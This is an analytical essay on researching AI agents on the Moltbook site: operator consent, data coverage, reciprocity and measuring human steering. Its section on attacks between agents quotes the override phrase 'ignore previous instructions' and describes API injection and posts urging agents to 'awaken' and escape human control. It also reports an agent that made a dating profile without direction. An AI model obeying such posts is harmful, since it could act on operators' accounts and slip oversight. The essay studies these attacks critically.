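# Studying other people's AI agents in public without their operators' consent: ethics and validity

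## AI agents in public, their operators and the Moltbook platform

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, to take actions such as running tools, sending messages or posting on websites, with little or no step-by-step human input. Every agent has an operator, the person or organisation that sets it up, pays for it and can instruct it. Some papers call the operator the "owner" or "user". Agents mostly work out of public view, on their operators' computers or inside companies. In late January 2026, many appeared publicly on Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site where only agents may post and people may only read. Within weeks, researchers were downloading millions of the posts, usually without asking the operators.

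### How an OpenClaw agent works

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under another name. The operator installs it on a home computer or rented server, connects it to a language model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and talks to it through a messaging app like Signal or Discord. The agent keeps running while the operator is away. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), an analysis of Moltbook's first 40 days, divides the software into three parts: a gateway, which manages connections and runs tools; skills, which are text files that each describe one capability; and the heartbeat, a scheduled wake-up at which the agent works through a checklist.

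An agent's character comes from plain text files in a folder on the same machine. According to an appendix of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw pastes these files into the model's input on every turn. SOUL.md holds the persona, which covers tone, manner and limits of behaviour. AGENTS.md holds the operating rules, MEMORY.md holds facts worth keeping between sessions, and USER.md holds the operator's name, time zone and personal notes. USER.md is especially important for anyone planning to study agents in public, because an agent has its operator's details in its input even when it is writing a post for strangers.

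Operators can put a lot of work into the persona file, or none. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends something short and sharp about tone, opinions and humour, and advises against a life story. An operator who writes nothing gets the default text from OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, which opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Agents on Moltbook write a lot about consciousness and identity, and some of that may come from these lines, which neither the operator nor the model wrote. Agents can also rewrite their own configuration, so even a researcher with a copy of SOUL.md could not be sure who wrote it.

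A platform enters this arrangement by supplying a skill file. Moltbook's file, skill.md, contains an instruction to add an entry to the agent's heartbeat checklist. Under that entry, if 30 minutes have passed since the last visit, the agent fetches a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follows it. From then on the cycle runs without human input. The scheduler wakes the agent, which downloads the current heartbeat.md, checks the feed, may comment or post, and then stays idle until the next wake-up.

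Accounts of the interval differ. The default in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation is 30 minutes, or an hour for some operators who connect through Anthropic, and any operator can change it. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes agents visiting Moltbook roughly every four hours in the early weeks, but cites a finding that their posting times did not reliably show this rhythm.

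Because heartbeat.md sits on Moltbook's server, the company can change what a whole population of agents does by editing one page. The model's input also includes other agents' posts. A single Moltbook post can therefore reflect the model's training, OpenClaw's default text, the operator's additions, Moltbook's checklist and whatever the agent has just read. The operator's influence is the hardest to determine. In *Best Of Moltbook*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander supposes that operators' instructions range from "Post about whatever you want" to text to post verbatim.

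### Moltbook's first ten months

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. An AI assistant built the site from his description, and he said publicly that he had not written any of the code. To join, an agent makes one call to the site's application programming interface (API), which lets programs use the site. A human then claims the agent by confirming an email address and posting on X. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the site claimed 1.5 million agents five days after work on it began, and they had posted just over 124,000 times.

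By then the cloud security company Wiz had gained access to Moltbook's database, as *Hacking Moltbook* describes. While browsing like ordinary visitors on 31 January, Wiz's researchers found a database key in the code that Moltbook sends to every browser. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about who may read which rows. Moltbook's had none, so anyone with the key could read and change everything in it, including login tokens for about 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. The database listed about 17,000 human owners. Wiz also found that anyone could register unlimited agents in a loop, and that a person could post as an "agent" with one hand-written web request.

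Schlicht's team fixed the security holes in four rounds, the last at 01:00 UTC on 1 February. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* had meanwhile made the problem public. Moltbook briefly went offline, reset every agent's key and came back online.

Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", at an average of 88 agents per person. The average is calculated correctly but doesn't fully support that conclusion. With about 124,000 posts from 1.5 million accounts, at least nine accounts in ten had never started a thread, and many were probably empty registrations that nobody was operating. The ratio describes sign-ups better than it describes who was writing. It does undermine the common assumption that each account is a separate participant with a separate person behind it.

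Until 1 February, anyone with the key to the open database could also edit any post or write as any agent. Most of the large datasets start at launch, so they include this period. Wiz questioned whether posts, votes and scores from those days can be trusted.

In February, Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep people out. The test is a lobster-themed arithmetic puzzle in garbled text, with a time limit that suits a language model better than a human reader. It stops someone typing by hand, but a person can still get through by giving the puzzle to a model or telling an agent what to write.

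On 10 March 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it was buying Moltbook. Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reports that Meta hired Schlicht and a co-founder, Ben Parr, and did not disclose the price. OpenAI had hired Steinberger the month before. Researchers who crawl Moltbook now are dealing with Meta and whatever terms it sets, rather than with the start-up, only a few days or weeks old, that ran the site in February.

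Moltbook was still running in late 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The number of agents on the site depends on which ones are counted. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) gives the site's figure for all registered agents in early March. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) counted only agents that had posted or commented by mid-June, and its total was about one-sixteenth as large.

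| Date (2026) | What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Registered agents | 2,852,409 | *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* |
| 9 March | Agents that had written a post | 120,811 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| 6 June | Registered agents | 2,895,874 | Moltbook's own counter |
| 6 June | Agents with a verified human owner | 206,839 | Moltbook's own counter |
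| 15 June | Agents that had posted or commented | 181,585 | Lai and colleagues |
| October (revision) | Active agents | about 185,000 | De Marzo, Marin and Garcia |

Registrations nearly stopped after the first five weeks. The counter rose by only about 43,000 between early March and early June. When a paper opens with "millions of agents", the figure refers to sign-ups. Fewer than 200,000 agents have done anything a researcher could record, and some of those share an operator.

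### Who has not agreed

Take a team that downloads a month of Moltbook posts. At least three parties may have had no say in it.

Operators have put their agents on Moltbook, a site with the tagline "Humans welcome to observe", and have usually claimed them in a public post on X, so they can hardly object to being seen. This doesn't settle whether they have agreed to be included in a research dataset. Some papers don't treat that as an open question. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) states that "no human subjects are involved" because language models generate the content. In research ethics, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains data in a way that brings the ethics rules into force. Zerhoudi and colleagues likewise state that agent identifiers do not correspond to human individuals.

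Often, though, the identifiers can be traced to a person. Lai and colleagues followed links from agents' profiles to X accounts and listed 2,525 agents with an identifiable user. They interviewed 11 people recruited from that list, and 53 operators answered a survey. These participants agreed to take part, but the study's main corpus holds 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents, and most of those agents' operators cannot have been invited, because they were not on the list.

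An operator may not know everything their agent does, and so may not know what they would be agreeing to. A computer science student had let an OpenClaw agent explore sites such as Moltbook. In February 2026 the student discovered that, without explicit direction, it had also made a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents act on people's behalf, and was screening matches.

The second party is the platform, which runs the servers that a crawler queries and sets the terms of service, the contract for anyone who uses the site or its API. Its interests differ from the operators', and permission from one is not permission from the other.

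Agents' posts and actions also involve people who never used these platforms. One MoltMatch profile used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. Moltbook posts contain email and IP addresses, some of which may belong to people who have no agent. None of these people agreed to anything, and a researcher who wanted to ask for their consent would first have to identify them.

### Watching agents and acting on them

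Researchers' obligations to operators depend a good deal on whether they interact with the agents. In passive collection, researchers record what agents post without posting, voting or otherwise contacting them. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) used only passive collection. It gathered all the posts and comments its researchers could retrieve from Moltbook's API up to 31 July, a total of 3,251,763 posts and 17,746,686 comments, from agents "not created, simulated, or controlled by us". The researchers say they generally do not know which models, prompts or tools the agents used.

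An intervention is a study in which researchers do something to running agents, such as posting content meant to change their behaviour. People on a forum can read a provocative post and ignore it, but an agent takes the post in as input next to its instructions and can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection is security researchers' term for text crafted so that a model treats it as a command. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, points out that many Moltbook accounts were people's personal agents, which could send email, manage calendars and sometimes read files or run commands. A researcher's test message could therefore cause an agent to act on its operator's inbox.

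During their own investigation, Wiz's researchers changed a public post and could not undo the change, though it did no great harm. To prove that outsiders could still write to the database, they replaced the title and text of a live post with a notice about a disclosure test. Moltbook's team then fixed the flaw, which locked Wiz out, so Wiz could not restore the post. Moltbook's team deleted the post some hours later.

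Some work falls between the two. Alexander connected a personal agent to Moltbook and found that its comments resembled the other comments there. As the agent's operator, Alexander fully consented to the experiment, but other people's agents could read everything it wrote.

### Measuring the right thing, and measuring it for long enough

Apart from the question of permission, a study can lack construct validity, meaning that its measures do not capture what they are named after. For example, a paper may claim to count posts by "autonomous agents" when it has counted posts from accounts on a site for agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) treats Moltbook as a valuable large testbed but finds that public traces alone cannot easily show how much of an action came from the agent's own decision-making and how much from a user's prompt. Researchers also start from different premises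 about autonomy. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as acting "with minimal human oversight", while Lai and colleagues describe them as agents that "human users configure and steer", though the two datasets overlap by about six weeks.

External validity concerns whether a finding holds for other agents, platforms and times. Changes to Moltbook's instruction files, including the heartbeat file, can undermine it. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of these files from 41 archived snapshots and compared the changes with the site's activity. Between 4 and 6 February, comments peaked at 2.2 million in one day. On 11 and 12 February, new posts surged to 148,897 a day while comments fell below 10,000. After a redesign of the heartbeat on 1 March, the daily number of posts halved. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute all three shifts to changes in the instructions. Two teams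 that each sampled only one of the February periods would have reached opposite conclusions about how much agents comment, and either could have presented what was largely the effect of one version of the instructions as a finding about how AI agents socialise.

Who wrote the text affects both validity and consent. The more of it operators wrote, the weaker a study's claims about autonomous agents are, and the harder it is to argue that the study involves no people. Any such study therefore raises the questions of whether the data is what the researchers think it is and whether they may collect it without the operators' consent.

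## Collecting agents' public posts, and what the collection misses

Researchers can study Moltbook without writing a crawler, because SimulaMet, a research centre in Oslo, publishes a copy of much of the site as the Moltbook Observatory Archive. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes the release covering the 78 days from 27 January to 14 April 2026, which holds 2,615,098 posts by 175,886 agents and 1,213,007 comments. Some of the first papers on Moltbook used earlier versions of the archive, so any gaps in it carry over to their results.

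### How the archive works

A program collects data passively through Moltbook's API. It fetches the 50 newest posts every two minutes, recounts word frequencies every 10 minutes, and refreshes agents' profiles every 15. Once an hour, it updates its list of topic communities and records site-wide totals.

The program saves what it receives in a database, and a second program exports one file per table per day. The archive includes the full text, author, time and score of each post and comment. Profiles include follower counts and a field for the operator's X handle. The archive leaves out the list of who follows whom, because clusters in that network could show which agents share an operator.

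Scores and comment counts change after a post goes up, so each export collects the previous seven days of posts and comments again. A newer copy of a record replaces the older one, and the export doesn't log what changed. The archive therefore has only the last collected score for each post.

### Attacks and warnings between agents

The archive contains prompt injection attempts that strangers aimed at other people's working agents, whereas benchmarks generally use attacks that researchers wrote for a test environment. Gautam and colleagues searched the posts for 11 text patterns, including "ignore previous instructions", phrases addressed to "AI agents reading this" and commands that call an API. They found 9,247 matching posts, 0.35% of the total, by 1,746 agents.

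Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, used an early version of the archive to study what happens when one agent tells others to do something. They labelled a post action-inducing if it contained any of a list of words that prompt action, such as "run", "execute", "must" and "how to". Of the 39,026 posts, 7,173 (18.4%) did. They then used keywords to sort 5,712 comments into endorsements, warnings, hostile remarks and everything else, and most fell into the last group. Warnings were a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than to other posts, and hostile remarks were rare under both.

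The measure is too loose to establish that agents regulate one another without a human moderator, which is how Manik and Wang interpret this result. Their word list also includes "do" and "use", so a post asking other agents what they do all day counts as action-inducing. Replies to a post about running code will also contain the word "risky" more often than replies to a post about poetry, whether or not anyone is correcting the author. Manik and Wang acknowledge that the data cannot show whether any agent carried out an instruction.

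In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from nine days of the archive, up to 5 February, for seven kinds of attack. They counted 15,915 instances. The most common, at 61.5%, was API injection, in which the text contains a ready-made request to a web service for the reading agent to send. Social engineering, which works by persuasion, made up 31.9%. Many of these posts urged agents to "awaken" and free themselves from human control. Prompt injection in the narrow sense, text that tries to override an agent's instructions directly, made up only 3.7%. If these proportions are roughly right, a safety test that consists mainly of override phrases misses most of the attacks agents met on Moltbook.

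Zhang and colleagues also found that about 17.0% of the replies discussed the attack as a philosophical idea, 7.5% warned against it or reported it, and 4.9% went along with it. However, an archive of posts is better evidence of what agents write than of what they have done, and a reply that goes along with an attack is only weak evidence that the agent did anything. In *moltbook data repository*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the maker of another public copy of Moltbook warns that language models made up many of the stories on the site, possibly a large majority.

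Zhang and colleagues' finding that Moltbook's ranking system amplified attacks looks doubtful. They report that attack posts scored a mean of 309.3 points, against 51.3 for other posts, but the four highest-scoring attack posts have 2.77 million points between them. That is 56% of the points that attack posts received if all 15,915 attack instances were separate posts, and a larger share if there were fewer posts.

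Those points were probably not honest votes. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) identified four accounts that wrote about a third of the comments collected up to 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Three of the four top attack posts came from these accounts. The highest post score is 730,718 in Zhang and colleagues' version of the archive, but only 8,014 in the April release. Moltbook probably removed the false votes, and the exporter then overwrote the old scores. A researcher starting from the April release could not reproduce the sixfold difference.

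### What the keyword patterns catch

Gautam and colleagues call the archive's labels approximate and acknowledge that nobody has formally tested their precision (the share of flagged posts that are labeled correctly) or recall (the share of real cases that get flagged). The 9,247 posts labeled as injection probably include some false positives and leave out some real attacks, because the pattern matches an agent that quotes "ignore previous instructions" to warn others but misses an attacker who rewords the phrase.

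Zhang and colleagues' labels have the same weakness. Their example of prompt injection is a post that describes a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and includes working code to exploit it. That post is a bug report or a tool for vote fraud, but it doesn't try to override any reader's instructions. They also found a cryptocurrency keyword in 55.5% of posts, but noted that the platform's name had inflated the figure. "MOLT" is a token as well as the first four letters of Moltbook, and it appeared in 44,094 of the 76,359 matching posts. The archive's own label, which is based on different patterns, classifies 64.1% of posts as cryptocurrency. Many of those posts may really be about cryptocurrency, since two communities devoted to creating tokens account for 19.1% of all posts, but nobody has checked the rest.

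The same label can also cover different things. The archive counts API commands as prompt injection, whereas Zhang and colleagues put them in a separate category. They counted about 590 cases of prompt injection and almost 9,800 of API injection in nine days. Neither figure is comparable to the archive's count of 9,247, which covers 78 days and leaves out comments.

The archive labels 374,844 posts, 14.3% of the total, as "duplicate spam" because the same agent had used the same title more than once. Gautam and colleagues give this label, the archive's most reliable, a precision of 100% by definition. That is true for repeated titles but not necessarily for spam, since the label would also cover an agent's daily reports if each one was different but titled "Daily update".

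A language model can tell a quotation from an attack better than a keyword list can. *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations* contains 44,376 posts that GPT-5.2 sorted into nine content categories and five levels of toxicity. Model labels also need checking against human judgements, but they at least depend on the whole post.

### Posts and comments that never reached the archive

The collector can retrieve up to 50 posts every two minutes, or 36,000 a day. That was enough in March and April, when the median day brought 20,421 posts. For 9 February, Gautam and colleagues report 371,085 posts, about 515 for each request, which could return only 50. They estimate that the archive caught fewer than 10% of that day's posts.

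In that passage, 371,085 is the number of posts on the platform, but it is also the peak of their chart of daily posts, which appears to plot the contents of the archive. It can't be both, because an archive that had caught fewer than 10% of that day's posts would hold at most about 37,000 of them.

The archive's total suggests that the number is the archive's own count. March and the first two weeks of April make up 45 of the 78 days. At the median rate, those days account for about 919,000 posts, which leaves 1.7 million for the 33 earlier days, or about 51,000 a day. That is well above the supposed limit of 36,000. This estimate is rough because it uses the median in place of the mean. But even if every day above the median had reached 35,000, the top of Gautam and colleagues' range for the calmer period, the earlier days would still average more than 41,000.

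So the archive must have collected posts faster than its default schedule allows, perhaps because the collector ran with different settings or also fetched older posts. The estimate of under 10% seems to be based on that schedule and is probably wrong. Anyone with the files can check this by counting the rows dated 9 February.

Other crawls don't confirm the spike. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a peak in posting two days later that was only about 40% as high. Li describes a collection of posts up to 10 February as exhaustive, but it contains 226,938 posts, fewer than the 371,085 that the archive paper gives for 9 February alone. If that figure is right, Li's collection cannot be complete, whether the figure is the platform's count or the archive's.

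Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, set out to collect every post up to 8 February and got 20,040. Zhang and colleagues' version of the archive already had 137,485 by 5 February, so Price and colleagues collected at most about one post in seven. They warn that the API may skip posts when the site is busy. The missing posts affect their findings about individual agents. In their data, the median account was active for 2.48 minutes, and 67.6% of posting accounts posted exactly once, compared with 28.5% in the archive. The archive's longer window explains part of the gap, but missing posts would also often make an agent that posted seven times look like one that posted once and left.

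A limit on collection can also distort the daily pattern of posting. Gautam and colleagues found posts spread almost evenly over the 24 hours, and attribute this to automation. Zhang and colleagues, working with the early part of the same archive, found clear peaks in North American and European business hours, and infer that people run most of the agents interactively. Price and colleagues found 54.8% of posts in just six hours of the day. Behaviour may have changed between February and April. But a collector that can take only 1,500 posts an hour misses posts in busy hours and not in quiet ones, which makes any population's activity look more even and therefore more automated.

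The archive's coverage of comments is much less complete than its coverage of posts. It has stored comments for only 173,157 (23.8%) of the 728,759 archived posts whose counter shows at least one. It began collecting comments on 2 February, six days after it began collecting posts. It may hold an even smaller share of all comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues had retrieved 6.7 million by 9 March, more than five times the archive's total, even though the archive covers a period that ran five weeks longer.

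Missing comments can reverse a conclusion. The archive lists 175,886 agents that posted and 19,356 that commented, which makes it look as if almost every agent on Moltbook posts and few reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues had far more of the comments and found that commenters consistently outnumbered posters among each day's active agents.

### Six measurements of reciprocity

Many papers on Moltbook ask whether agents hold conversations or merely broadcast. A common test is reciprocity, the share of links in a network that are returned. If agent A has commented on something by agent B, there is a link from A to B. If B has also commented on something by A, the two form a mutual pair, which contains two links. The formula is therefore:

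reciprocity = 2 × mutual pairs ÷ links

Published values range from just under 1% to nearly 20%. The highest comes from *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), which covers Moltbook's first three and a half days. The table applies the formula to the counts in each paper. For Holtz and for Price and colleagues, the number of mutual pairs can be calculated from their totals of one-way and undirected links.

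| Study | Days covered | What makes a link | Links | Mutual pairs | Stated value | Formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 12 | Comment on a post | 109,032 | 520 | 0.954% | 0.95% |
| Li | 14 | Comment on a post | 68,207 | 371 | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 | Interaction between two agents | 1,151,825 | 18,855 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 | Reply to a post or comment | 149,065 | 3,083 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
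| Gautam and colleagues | 78 | Comment on a post | 127,238 | 1,774 | 5.85% | 2.8% |
| Holtz | 3.5 | Reply to a post or comment | 70,145 | 6,899 | 19.7% | 19.7% |

Five of the six papers fit the formula, so a difference in arithmetic doesn't explain the spread among them. The sixth, the archive paper, states a value about twice what its own counts give. Agents that comment on their own posts may be the cause. A link from an agent to itself is its own reverse, so a program that checks each link for a returning one would count it as returned. About 3,900 such agents would account for the whole difference. That number is plausible because 14.6% of the comments in the archive are by agents on their own posts, but this explanation is a guess. Until someone checks the code, 2.8% is the better figure to use.

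The definition of a link matters more. Suppose A comments on B's post and B answers A in the same thread. Holtz counts B's answer as returning the link, while Li, the archive, and Price and colleagues count the link as returned only if B also comments on one of A's posts. The narrower definition leaves out the most ordinary kind of conversation on a forum. Price and colleagues had to use it because the API gave them only direct comments on posts, and they call their result a lower bound. Holtz's data includes roughly 8,000 replies to comments, which in principle is enough to create most of the 6,899 mutual pairs.

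Missing comments also lower measured reciprocity. Suppose a crawl catches each link with probability *p*, independently of the others. It keeps a fraction *p* of the links, but it keeps a mutual pair only if it catches both links, which has probability *p*². Measured reciprocity is then *p* times the true value, so it would be half the true value if the crawl caught half the links.

Li's collection has 11.6% of the comments on the site, and 39% of those have no author name, so only about 7% of all comments could form a link. If the collection had captured a random 7% of links, a measured 1.09% would mean a true value of about 15%. That estimate is too high, because several comments can support the same link, and because Li collected early comments more fully than later ones and then favoured busy posts. But it shows that 1.09% could easily be several times too low.

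The share of comments collected seems to affect measured reciprocity more than the length or timing of the collection window. In Price and colleagues' daily figures, reciprocity was 0.71% on 30 January and 0.42% on 31 January, both within the period for which Holtz found 19.7%. Price and colleagues had 3,040 comments for 30 January, compared with about 57,600 in Holtz's data.

Two of the results are hard to reconcile. The April release has 3.5 times as many comments as the early version of the archive that Zhang and colleagues used, yet it produces fewer links and fewer mutual pairs. The narrower definition could explain the missing pairs, but it can hardly explain the missing links, because 88.8% of the comments in the early version were direct replies to posts. The two papers may have filtered the comments differently, or the later release may have lost some.

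All six values are below 20%, the lowest figure these papers cite for human networks, so the general finding that agents rarely return attention may well be right. Li's more specific claim, that reciprocity on Moltbook is 23 times lower than in human networks, depends on a narrow definition and a thin sample. The human figures aren't directly comparable either. The 22% that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for Twitter is the share of follower relationships that are mutual. Following someone back takes one click, whereas commenting on their posts is possible only if they have written some. A fair comparison would use the same crawler, limits and definition of a link on a human forum such as Reddit.

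## Telling human steering from agent behaviour

Human steering, which some papers call puppeteering, is any influence an operator has on what an agent posts. Even a complete copy of Moltbook would show which account posted what, and when, but not whether the agent picked the subject or the operator typed the text. How much steering matters depends on its strength and on what the researcher wants to claim.

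### A scale of steering

An operator's involvement ranges from dictating a post word for word to installing the agent, connecting it to Moltbook and never giving it another instruction.

| What the operator does | Claims this undermines | Claims that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Dictates the text | How agents write, reason or argue | How other agents respond to the post |
| Prompts a single post | That the agent chose the topic or the moment | How the model writes about that topic |
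| Writes a persona file | That models have these interests or values by themselves | How agents behave as people really set them up |
| Leaves topics to the platform's suggestions | That many agents arrived at a topic independently | How agents differ when they get the same suggestions |
| Adds nothing after setup | That the behaviour comes from the model, not from OpenClaw's default text | Most claims about unattended agents |

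Suppose an operator writes a hostile post by hand and 200 agents reply. Researchers can use the replies to study how agents respond to hostility, but they can't use the post to study whether agents become hostile, because a person wrote it.

Operators do much of their steering through the persona file and similar material. Of the 53 operators whom Lai and colleagues surveyed, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds made changes at least once a week. Thirty-eight had given the agent a persona or material of their own. These operators ran unusually distinctive agents, so others may do less. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a security analysis of Moltbook, concludes that an agent there works "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor", though it notes that some operators probably give their agents a lot of freedom.

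One operator whom Lai and colleagues interviewed used an agent to promote a project. According to the agent, the operator set the strategy of raising the subject indirectly and pitching only when asked, while the agent chose the threads and wrote every post itself. A researcher who counted those posts as evidence of what agents like to discuss would mistake the operator's advertising strategy for the agent's preferences.

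*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) looked for this kind of influence across the platform. It matched 10,659 agents to their owners' accounts on X and compared each pair on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. The owners' posts on X were older than the agents, so the agents can't have shaped them. The resemblance doesn't show how directly the owners steered their agents, since a persona file and a dictated post would both make an agent sound like its owner.

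The platform's suggestions are easier to trace, because Moltbook published them. Its skill file suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, ask for advice on a tricky problem, or start a discussion about agent life. Before the security shutdown at the end of January, the phrase "my human" and its variants appeared in 17.2% of the content Li collected. Anyone who didn't know about the skill file could easily have taken the phrase for vocabulary that agents had developed among themselves.

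Outsiders can steer an agent too. In *Autoreflection*, a philosophical study of Moltbook agents, Lewis (2026) points out that a prompt injection can lead an agent to edit its own SOUL.md. A stranger's text would then shape every later post, and the operator might not know.

### How Li measures steering from timing

Li's paper, dated 12 February 2026, tries to detect steering without reading the posts. An agent that runs on its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals. A person who prompts an agent does so whenever the idea strikes, which breaks the rhythm. Li measures the rhythm with the coefficient of variation, which compares the spread of the gaps between an agent's posts with their average length:

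coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Two hypothetical agents each post five times in 16 hours. Agent A posts at 00:00, 04:00, 08:30, 12:00 and 16:00, with gaps of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.35 hours, so the coefficient of variation is 0.09. Agent B posts at 00:00, 00:30, 01:00, 02:00 and 16:00, with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Its mean gap is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 5.78 hours and the coefficient of variation is 1.44.

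Li treats a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Li would therefore class Agent A as autonomous and Agent B as human-influenced. The calculation excludes gaps of under a second, and it excludes comments because agents often comment in reaction to something. It also requires at least five posts per author, which only 9,838 of the 55,932 authors had.

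| Coefficient of variation | Li's category | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

The top two rows add up to the 15.3% that Li reports as autonomous, and the bottom two to the 54.8% reported as human-influenced. These percentages cover only authors who posted at least five times, because the method cannot classify the other 82%. Among all authors, 2.7% are classified as autonomous and 9.6% as human-influenced.

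### What a heartbeat does to the gaps

A heartbeat only makes an agent check Moltbook regularly, and the agent may or may not post after checking. The method, however, assumes that an agent running on a heartbeat posts regularly.

Suppose it posts at each heartbeat with probability *p*, independently of what it did before. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then follows a geometric distribution, with a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1−*p*)/*p*. Dividing the second by the first gives:

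coefficient of variation = √(1−*p*)

| Chance of posting at each heartbeat | Coefficient | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Very regular |
| 90% | 0.32 | Regular |
| 75% | 0.50 | Boundary of regular and mixed |
| 50% | 0.71 | Mixed |
| 25% | 0.87 | Mixed |
| 12.5% | 0.94 | Mixed |

So an agent that runs without human intervention counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats. Many operators would try to prevent such frequent posting. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints the rules for an agent called SENTINEL, which tell it to prefer commenting, to start threads only when it has something substantial to say, and not to act when in doubt. SENTINEL's *p* falls as it follows these rules more closely, which makes it look less autonomous.

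The length of the heartbeat cancels out of the formula, but it still affects the likely value of *p*. Li gives Moltbook's interval as at least four hours, but the skill file that Zerhoudi and colleagues quote sets it at 30 minutes. An agent that wakes every four hours and always posts has a coefficient of 0. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and posts once every four hours on average has a *p* of one in eight and a coefficient of 0.94. Both agents post at the same average rate without human input.

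Neither interval fits the agents that Li classes as autonomous, which posted a median of 11.3 times a day. A four-hour heartbeat allows six visits a day, so the agents would have had to post about twice per visit, and alternating very short and very long gaps would have made their posting irregular. A 30-minute heartbeat allows 48 visits, so 11.3 posts would mean a *p* of about 0.24 and a coefficient of 0.87, well inside the mixed category. A timer that posts every two hours or so fits much better. Many of the "autonomous" accounts may therefore have run on schedules that their operators set specifically for posting.

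That would be a problem, because regular timing doesn't show who wrote the text. A short script that posts the same advertisement every two hours has a coefficient near zero. Zhang and colleagues found one operation that had posted the same text for minting CLAW tokens 2,411 times under 136 agent names. Li gives a group of 156 posts about "CLAW Mint" as an example of a topic that autonomous agents dominate, counting 64% of the posts as autonomous. Some of those posts may well have been spam sent on a timer.

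Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts, but argues that keeping up steady four-hour intervals over dozens of posts would take sustained effort. That is true for someone prompting by hand, but an operator can automate the prompts with one line of configuration in a computer's built-in scheduler.

### Why an unattended agent can look irregular

The formula never gives a result above 1.0, so occasional posting can't by itself explain why 54.8% of authors scored higher than that. Some agents with only five or six posts will score above 1.0 by chance. For the rest, the rate of posting must have changed over time.

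Human prompting could disturb the timing of an agent's activity, but so could other things. In *Agents of Chaos*, where researchers ran OpenClaw agents themselves, most of the seemingly autonomous actions still involved a person who noticed a failure, restarted a job or triggered a heartbeat by hand. Some agents had no working scheduler for the first few days because of software bugs. These interventions and bugs disturb the timing but need not change what the agent writes.

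Gaps in the data have the same effect. If an agent posts at every heartbeat and a crawler records each post at random with probability *q*, the coefficient of variation of the recorded intervals is √(1−*q*). If the agent posts at each heartbeat only with probability *p*, the coefficient is √(1−*pq*).

Li's collection has such gaps. Lewis used a public dataset of 290,251 posts from Moltbook's first twelve days, so Li's 226,938 posts from fourteen days are at most 78% of the total. If the missing posts were spread at random, an agent would have had to post at 96% of its heartbeats to count as autonomous. They probably weren't spread at random, so the effect on any one agent could be larger or smaller.

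Zerhoudi and colleagues give a direct example of automation with irregular timing. They calculated the same coefficient for the 100 most active agents that were still running in March, counting posts and comments together, and found 99 of them irregular by a threshold of 0.7. Yet most of these agents had a median gap of under four minutes. The busiest produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person to have been typing them. The agents worked in rapid bursts with long pauses between them, as a program does when it handles a batch of requests and then waits.

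### The shutdown as a test

Li acknowledges having no posts whose real origin is known, so the main check on the method is a natural experiment, the shutdown after the security breach, when Moltbook reset every agent's login token. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first and that the coefficient therefore measures something real.

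The paper says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the times it gives, from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 UTC on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. A restart at 13:25 on 2 February would make it 44 hours and fits better with other evidence. Li counts 101 comments from the four bot-farm accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline all day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a spike in activity on the same date. If Moltbook was back on 2 February and the analysis used the 3 February cut-off given in the paper's methods, the "first six hours" began a day late.

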